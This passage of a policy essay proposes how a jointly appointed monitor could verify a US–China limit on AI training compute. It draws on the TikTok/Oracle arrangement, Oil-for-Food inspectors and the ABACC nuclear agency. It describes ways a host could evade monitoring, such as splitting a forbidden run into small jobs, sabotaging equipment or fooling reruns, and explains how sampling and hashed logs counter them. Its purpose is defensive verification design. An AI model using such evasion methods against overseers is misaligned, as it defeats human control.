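| Who can keep it out? | Nobody, without breaking the agreement | The host state |

### Whether either side would accept Oracle's role in reverse

If a firm approved by Beijing took on Oracle's role at an American AI company, its engineers would control access to the company's systems and read its source code. Washington would almost certainly refuse to allow this. American officials rejected the TikTok plan even though the inspector was American, and they would have much less reason to trust one that Beijing had approved.

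Beijing would have equally good reasons to keep Oracle out of a Chinese AI company, since Oracle sells cloud services to the US military and must obey American courts. China could also use its laws to block the inspection. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China began requiring companies to get permission to export personalized recommendation technology, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm. The requirement also explains why an American intelligence official doubted in 2024 that Oracle would ever receive TikTok's source code.

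Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A treaty inspector might not count as either, but a company that wanted to delay an inspection could ask for a ruling on whether the article applies and wait for the answer.

Inspection is still possible under these laws. TikTok says Oracle could already read its code, so Chinese officials either permitted this or chose not to stop it. But permission that officials can withdraw is a poor basis for a treaty. China would have to change its rules in advance, or a company that cooperated with inspectors might be punished at home. American rules pose a similar problem, because showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen can count as an export even inside the United States.

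The two governments would be more likely to accept a firm that could only watch and report, with no power to host systems or block them. They would still have to find one they both trusted, a problem the United Nations faced in 1996.

### The firms that inspected Iraq's trade

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council cut off most of Iraq's trade. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, which began operating in December 1996, Iraq could sell oil again if the money went into a UN-controlled bank account and paid mainly for food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil before the programme ended in 2003. Saybolt, a Dutch company, checked the oil exports. Lloyd's Register, a British firm, checked the imports until the UN replaced it with Cotecna, a Swiss company, in December 1998.

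In Iraq, private inspectors worked under an international mandate, and several of the governments behind that mandate distrusted the Iraqi state. But Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, so it had far less power to bargain than China or the United States would have.

Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, led the Independent Inquiry Committee that investigated the programme. Its *Interim Report* (2005) found that the UN had broken its own bidding rules in choosing all three of its first contractors, partly to balance the interests of member states. Credit Suisse ranked first in every category of the UN treasury's comparison of banks, but the contract went to Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP), a French bank that Iraq preferred. The United States had objected to a Swiss bank because Switzerland had secrecy laws and did not yet belong to the UN, and because Saddam Hussein's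 family kept accounts there.

The UN chose the inspectors in much the same way. Bureau Veritas, a French company, bid $1.1 million less than Lloyd's to inspect incoming goods for the first six months. UN officials thought another French contractor would be "unacceptable" after the choice of the bank, so they negotiated only with Lloyd's. Saybolt won the oil inspection contract after the UN improperly let it cut its price.

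It is reasonable to consider political balance when choosing an inspector, because a competent firm that both sides accept is more useful than an excellent one that either side rejects. But the UN did not properly record or disclose its reasons, which left the contractors open to suspicion later. The American objection shows that a firm from a neutral country will not automatically satisfy both rivals.

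BNP had the most damaging conflict of interest. It held the UN's money and also financed about three-quarters of the oil purchases for private clients. The UN needed to know who was really buying the oil, but some of those clients wanted to stay hidden. BNP does not appear to have stopped any payments when Iraq began demanding illegal surcharges from buyers, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). A cloud company that inspected AI data centers could face a similar conflict, because it might want the operators as customers.

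The inspection firms had problems of their own. Twice in 2001, a Saybolt inspector took a bribe to let a tanker load more oil than the UN had approved. This stopped after the tanker's captain alerted the authorities. Saybolt's managing director also asked Iraq's oil minister to allocate oil to a Dutch company that was a Saybolt client, though the inquiry had no evidence that he profited or neglected his duties. Kojo Annan, the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, had ties to Cotecna and tried to help it win its contract. The inquiry found no evidence that his father influenced the choice.

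Volcker's team found no systematic failure by any of the three inspection firms, but it did not fully review their performance, and Saybolt would not let it interview inspectors. The complaints about staffing come mainly from Congress. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing cited Iraqi officials who described undermanned Cotecna posts, and witnesses who accused Cotecna inspectors of taking bribes. None of these allegations was a finding of the inquiry. Saybolt told the U.S. Senate that there were very few irregularities, but that many Iraqi officials were hostile and the monitoring equipment was often broken or missing. Without working meters, inspectors have to rely more on figures from the people they are checking.

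Even a perfect inspection would have missed most of the cheating. The firms compared each cargo with its UN-approved contract, and a kickback could be hidden in the contract price. In 2001, for instance, a DaimlerChrysler manager signed a contract to sell Iraq's oil ministry an armored van for 149,484.50 German marks. The true price was 135,895 marks, and the difference matched a 10 percent kickback he had agreed to in a separate document. A Cotecna inspector at the border would have found that the van matched its contract.

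Iraq collected about $1.8 billion through such kickbacks and the oil surcharges. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme* valued its income from smuggling oil outside the programme at $10.99 billion, about six times as much. The contractors had no mandate to report smuggling. An AI monitor that could visit only declared data centers would likewise miss a state that obeyed every rule there but trained a forbidden model somewhere else.

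### How a host state can obstruct inspectors

Iraq began limiting the UN Oil-for-Food Programme's staff before any of them arrived. UN weapons inspectors could already enter the country without visas, travel freely and visit any site without notice. Iraqi negotiators refused to give Oil-for-Food staff the same rights, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). The final agreement required visas, restricted travel to official duties and let staff see documents only after discussing them with Iraqi officials. Staff also had to "coordinate" with the authorities, a word that Iraq later used to make UN observers travel with ministry escorts.

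Iraqi intelligence watched the UN observers. UN staff believed their Baghdad headquarters was full of listening devices. The drivers for the head of the UN operation had to brief Iraqi officials on him every two or three weeks. Farid Zarif, who became the operation's deputy head, told the inquiry that "Iraq monitored the United Nations more than the United Nations monitored Iraq". A host that knows where inspectors are going next has time to remove evidence, so this kind of surveillance can ruin an inspection even if the inspectors are never denied entry.

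The private inspectors were more exposed than the UN's own staff because many of them worked at remote posts. Some reported hearing guns cocked behind them, and others said armed men had lined up in front of their work area and taken aim.

Iraq could also expel UN staff. In June 2001 it ordered out the operation's chief of security, who in his superior's opinion "became too good at his job". Three months later it gave five more staff members 72 hours to leave. An Iraqi official told the UN, "We have evidence but will not disclose it in this case". The UN replied that Iraq had no legal right to expel them, but moved them out within the deadline because it feared for their safety. Staffan de Mistura, an earlier head of the operation, found that Iraqi officials often backed down when challenged if they had nothing to support an expulsion.

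ByteDance could not have done most of this to a monitor in the United States. It could not have canceled a visa, and American police could have investigated any threats. A great power hosting treaty inspectors could do everything Iraq did, and it could also use less confrontational methods, such as approving visas slowly or declaring a building unsafe to enter. Treaty negotiators could agree to treat an unexplained expulsion as a violation in itself, but that would discourage expulsions only if the other government was willing to act on the violation.

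### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil found a way to reduce this danger. Both had advanced nuclear programs, and each wanted to be sure the other was not building a bomb. In the mid-1980s their presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, decided the two countries should be open with each other about nuclear matters. In July 1991 their successors' governments signed an agreement to use nuclear materials only for peaceful purposes. The agreement created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which began work in April 1992.

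Inspectors from Brazil and Argentina visit nuclear sites in each other's countries. In 2009 Brazilians made 58 visits to Argentina and Argentines made 60 to Brazil, according to the news agency IPS. The inspectors look for signs that someone has diverted nuclear material to a forbidden use. If a plant's records showed 500 kilograms of uranium and the inspectors could find only 480, the operator would have to explain the difference.

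Argentina and Brazil share control of ABACC equally. Workshop slides from the agency (2019) describe a governing commission with two members from each country. One Argentine and one Brazilian serve as secretaries, and each technical department has an officer from each side. The agency can call on about 50 inspectors from each country, who are national experts rather than permanent staff.

ABACC is the third of four layers of control, after the plant operator and the national nuclear authority. The fourth is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which applies its own safeguards under an agreement with both countries and ABACC. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* said of the arrangement that "it works", although its many interfaces make it complicated.

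Brazil and Argentina accept this partly because each relies on its own citizens to inspect the other's plants. If Argentina harassed a Brazilian inspector, Brazil could do the same to the next Argentine inspector. The IAEA provides an outside opinion if the two countries disagree. The agreement also let both countries keep their nuclear industries, and ABACC emphasizes that the agreement recognizes their sovereign right to develop nuclear technology.

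ABACC's history is harder to copy. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes the agency as the result of a process of confidence building, so its inspections followed some years of improving relations. The United States and China would be relying on inspections to create trust that they do not yet have. They would also risk more by admitting inspectors. Every ABACC inspector is an expert from the neighboring country's nuclear program, and a Chinese engineer with similar expertise could learn a great deal from an American AI data center. Uranium is also easier to account for than software, since an inspector can weigh it and nobody can copy it.

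### The case for a commercial intermediary

A private firm could offer expertise that governments would struggle to hire. Many of the people who know how a large data center should look and run work for companies, and the American agencies already have trouble hiring enough staff to monitor ordinary security agreements. At first, skilled inspectors could matter more than new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet ready.

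Firms can also start quickly. The UN signed its agreement with Iraq on May 20, 1996, and had contracts with both inspection companies by August 30, just over a hundred days later. ABACC needed about nine months from signature to its first work, after years of diplomacy. The UN could also put the goods inspection contract out to bid again and replace Lloyd's, whereas governments cannot easily replace an agency they created by treaty.

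Lawyers could also adapt the two governments' contract from the TikTok draft, which already contains terms for an inspector's access, deadlines, payment and protection from retaliation. This would be much faster than having diplomats write new terms.

The terms in the TikTok draft depended on American agencies to enforce them. If China or the United States broke its contract with a monitor, the firm probably couldn't get into a guarded building by suing. Either government could also harm the firm's other business. A company that sells services in both countries would know that it could lose a large market over an unwelcome report, while a company with no business in either might lack the necessary expertise.

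A firm's loyalties can also be hard to see. BNP's obligations to its private clients conflicted with its obligations to the UN, which did not know the full extent of BNP's dealings with them. An ABACC inspector is obviously loyal to his own country, but an inspector from the other country has the same access in return. Two rival governments could combine these approaches by hiring a firm's technicians and equipment and sending their own inspectors to work beside the technicians. The firm would supply much of the skill, and neither government would have to rely on the firm's word alone.

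## How a jointly appointed monitor could work at an AI data center

Suppose two rival states agree not to train AI models above a certain size in data centers they have declared to each other. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers in it until it does well on examples. Negotiators could write the limit as a total number of arithmetic operations, such as 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A site with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about a month to reach that limit.

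No two states have tried this, but states could combine clauses from the 2022 TikTok draft with tools from technical research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the job into checking that the computing a state declares happened as described and obeyed the rules, and checking that no undeclared computing took place at known or hidden data centers. A monitor inside a declared site can do much of this, but governments would need intelligence agencies, satellite images and whistleblowers to find hidden data centers.

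### Declaring the site and its chips

The host state would begin by listing the site's location, the model and serial number of every AI chip, the power supply and the network cables leaving the building. Because some of this is sensitive, the host could give the full list only to the monitor and send the other state a hash, a string computed from the list, as TikTok planned to do with phone numbers. The hash would not reveal the list to the other state, but it would change if the host later altered the list.

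Inspectors would then walk through the building and compare the chips with the list. At one minute per chip, ten inspectors could check all 10,000 in a little over two working days. Seals on the equipment racks would show whether anyone had opened the racks between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but says it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts its methods by how much access a state must give. This design would require a lot of access, because the host would have to admit foreign inspectors and their equipment.

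### Approving the monitor and its software

Both states would have to approve the monitor. They could agree on one firm and two reserves before the limit took effect, so that a dispute would not leave the site unmonitored. A dismissal would become final only after the firm had delivered its report for the current month. The data center's operator would pay a year's fees in advance into escrow, as the TikTok draft required for the source code inspector. Inspectors from both states would work beside the firm's technicians.

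The monitor's software poses a greater risk to the host than its staff do. It would run close to the host's most valuable AI models, and someone could have hidden a function in it that copies the models. The other state would worry that the host had tampered with the software so that it missed violations. Both states would therefore read the source code before anyone installed the software.

The states could review a monitoring program's code far more thoroughly than Oracle could have read TikTok's 2 billion lines, because the program can be small. If it had 50,000 lines, one engineer reading 400 lines an hour would finish in about three weeks, and each state could assign a dozen engineers and its own AI models to the job.

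Each state would then compile the code on its own computers. If the two results matched exactly, both states would digitally sign the program, and the monitor's equipment would run only software with both signatures. To avoid the mismatches that Britain's evaluators had with Huawei's software, the two states should choose programming tools that always produce the same file from the same code. Updates would also need both signatures. The TikTok draft's rule that silence counts as approval would fit poorly here, since neither state would want to run a program it had not read.

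Even a trustworthy monitoring program could be running on hardware that someone has tampered with. To check for this, the states could buy more monitoring devices than they need, let each side take apart a random sample, and install the rest. A manufacturer or spy who had altered several devices would risk being caught, though the method is less likely to detect changes to only one or two.

### Logging the work

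The operator would record every job that ran on the chips. An entry would give the start and end times, the chips used, the program, the data, the model before and after the job, and the number of operations. The underlying code and data would stay in the building. Every hour, the operator would send a hash of the log to the monitor and both states. This would prevent the operator from rewriting an entry after learning that the monitor planned to check it. The operator should also mix a secret random number into each hash so that the other state could not identify entries by guessing.

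The log would let the monitor add up the operations in a training run that the operator had split into several jobs. Engineers often stop a training run and restart it from the last saved version of the model, so the model at the end of one job has the same hash as the model at the start of the next. Monitoring software could link the jobs by their matching hashes and total their operations. Ten linked jobs of 2×10²⁴ operations each would total twice the limit, even though each job is well below it.

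The hardest part is showing that the log is complete, because the monitor cannot check a job that nobody recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that would capture, hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a cluster of AI chips. If the monitor later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs accounted for that traffic. The two states would not need to agree on a processor they both trusted, which is an advantage when each suspects the other's chips. The traffic record would not show whether a job obeyed the treaty, so the monitor would still need to examine the jobs.

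Power meters offer another check, because busy chips use more electricity than idle ones. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that power readings alone could miss hidden computing as large as the declared capacity. With recomputation and other strict conditions, the amount that could be missed fell to about 6 percent of declared capacity. Meters are therefore useful only alongside other checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports finer measurements of the current supplied to a newer chip, an Nvidia H200, in an instrumented test setup. A working data center would be harder to monitor because thousands of chips run different jobs at once.

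### Checking a random sample

To check a log entry, the monitor would run the job again. The operator would copy the program, data and starting model to a small on-site cluster of computers that both states had inspected and locked. If the rerun produced the model or output recorded in the log, that would confirm the entry was accurate. The monitor would then erase the cluster.

The operator must not know in advance which log entries the monitor will choose. After the operator sent the hash of the log, each state would submit a sealed random number. The states would then reveal both numbers, and the monitoring software would combine them to pick the entries. As long as one state chose its number at random, the other could not steer the selection.

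If 1 percent of the entries have false descriptions and the monitor checks 300 entries at random, the chance that all 300 are accurate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The monitor therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. In general, if a share *p* of the entries is false and the monitor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

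| Share of entries that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 1 percent | 63 percent | 95 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 26 percent | 95 percent |

Three hundred checks work about as well on a log of a million entries as on one of 10,000. The size of each entry matters much more than the number of entries, because the operator could record a forbidden training run as a single job among thousands of small ones. A sample that treated all jobs equally would probably miss it.

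The monitor should therefore sample equal amounts of computing instead of whole jobs. If the example site housed its chips in servers of eight, it would have 1,250 servers and 900,000 server-hours in a 30-day month. The monitor would pick 300 of those server-hours. A run that reached the limit within the month would occupy nearly the whole site, so the first few checks would almost certainly include it. A run that used 1 percent of the site would need almost eight years to reach the limit. If the limit were lower or the state had many data centers, the monitor would need more checks and would have to combine results from all declared sites.

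Repeating 300 server-hours would take ten comparable servers 30 hours and use about 0.03 percent of the site's monthly computing. Storage could cost more than the chips, because servers in a large training run constantly exchange intermediate results. The monitor could repeat one server's hour only if the operator had saved everything that server received from the others, and the operator would have to keep this data for every server until the monitor had chosen which hours to repeat.

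The 95 percent figure assumes that the log is complete, the selection is random and the rerun always exposes a false description. If the rerun exposed only half of the false descriptions, the chance of catching at least one would fall to 78 percent. If it also wrongly failed one accurate entry in 1,000, a site with an entirely accurate log would have a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm each month.

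Rerunning a computation can give slightly different results even if it was described accurately, because AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The monitor would have to allow for small differences without letting a false description pass, and would repeat any failed check before reporting it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists among the unsolved problems how to recognize code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

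### What the monitor reports

At the end of each month, the monitor would send both states the same message at the same time. It would contain the name of the site, the period covered, and either "consistent" or "not consistent". The states could agree to include a few more details, such as how many checks the monitor had requested and how many it had completed.

The number of completed checks matters because a host with something to hide might prefer that the equipment break before it fails a check. In nuclear nonproliferation, governments can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, and an AI treaty could allow the same presumption. The monitor might give the operator a week to repair faulty equipment and then report "not consistent" if too many checks were still missing.

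Such a brief message would be alarming if it were negative, because "not consistent" could mean anything from missing records to a forbidden model, and the other state would want to know which before it retaliated. As a second step, the treaty could have inspectors from both states watch the disputed check inside the building and then release a slightly longer statement. Oracle could have suspended TikTok, but the monitor should not be able to shut down the chips, because whoever controlled the switch would have power over the host's computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

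The brief report would also leave the monitor with fewer secrets that could be stolen. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organization that held the details of two rivals' data centers would attract far more capable attackers. If the models and code never left the host's building, no one could steal them from the monitor's offices.

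### Which tools exist

Several tools can make such a brief report easier to believe by letting each state check part of the process itself, though some are not ready.

| Tool | State of development | Effect on trust in the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and seals | Usable now | Small, unless inspectors from both states take part |
| Code review and matching builds | Usable now for small programs | Each state can check the monitor's software |
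| Hashed logs | Usable now | The monitor cannot secretly alter a log |
| Network recorders | Proposed | Both states can examine the device |
| Power and current sensors | Under test | Both states can examine the sensors, but the readings are weak evidence alone |
| Recomputation in a jointly secured cluster | Proposed, with unsolved technical problems | A fixed test replaces much of the monitor's judgment |
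| Security features in AI chips | Some versions in use, but not secure enough for this purpose | Less trust in the monitor, but more in the chip's maker |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programs | Usable with little preparation; effectiveness unclear | Evidence from people the monitor does not control |

In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judged that a determined state could probably get around the technical tools until researchers made substantial progress on them. The 2026 work on network recorders and power readings addresses some of the gaps, but nobody has shown all the parts working together in a large data center.

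*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a separate framework for auditing AI companies, with four levels of assurance. The highest would combine short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, but the framework's designers consider it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A state that refused to sign without that level would have to wait. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, which suggests that a more practical approach would be to start with many inspectors in the building and use fewer as the equipment proved reliable.

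Even a perfect monitor could verify only the rule the negotiators wrote. Training methods improve, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in a few years may be more capable, and more dangerous, than one trained with the same number today. The states would need to revise the limit regularly, because the monitor would correctly report "consistent" even after the limit stopped serving its purpose.

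### What AI companies already accept

American AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Although these evaluators study how models behave and how companies manage the risks, rather than how much computing a data center has used, their contracts show how much independence a company will grant an outsider when no government requires it.

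Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the company's August report. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's report, so they depended on Anthropic for the facts.

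On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Under its test of independence, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Oracle would fail that test at the TikTok joint venture. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov, 2026), describes the other terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. The company gave up its veto but could require redactions in narrow categories chosen in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

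The first major assessment after the announcement came out three weeks later, under broader redaction rights. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material.

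That is close to what a treaty monitor would do, and it shows the difficulty, because readers learned METR's verdict but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A count of training operations should be less ambiguous. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or disprove. A state's declaration that it has stayed below 10²⁵ operations is precise enough.

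OpenAI allows less. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, it announced assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its assessment in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks examining a few models and selected tests. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, it takes no payment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

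Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people at OpenAI for four months and a right to explain the limits of their work publicly. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

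| Term | Monitor in the TikTok draft | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anything the monitor considers necessary | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Company's power over the report | None over reports to the agencies | No veto since October 2026, but redactions | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
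| Who reads the findings | The agencies | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions; a board committee sees everything |

These evaluators publish their work, which a CFIUS monitor would not have done, so the redactions do not necessarily make them weaker than the monitor. A company has better reasons to keep a trade secret out of a report its competitors can read than to withhold it from a government office with a duty of confidentiality. The more important difference is that a company under a security agreement could not have kept a finding from the agencies. A treaty intermediary would need the same right to see everything inside the site, even though it would pass on much less.

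Six American AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments with deadlines requires the auditors to report to the government or lets officials veto the companies' choice of auditor.
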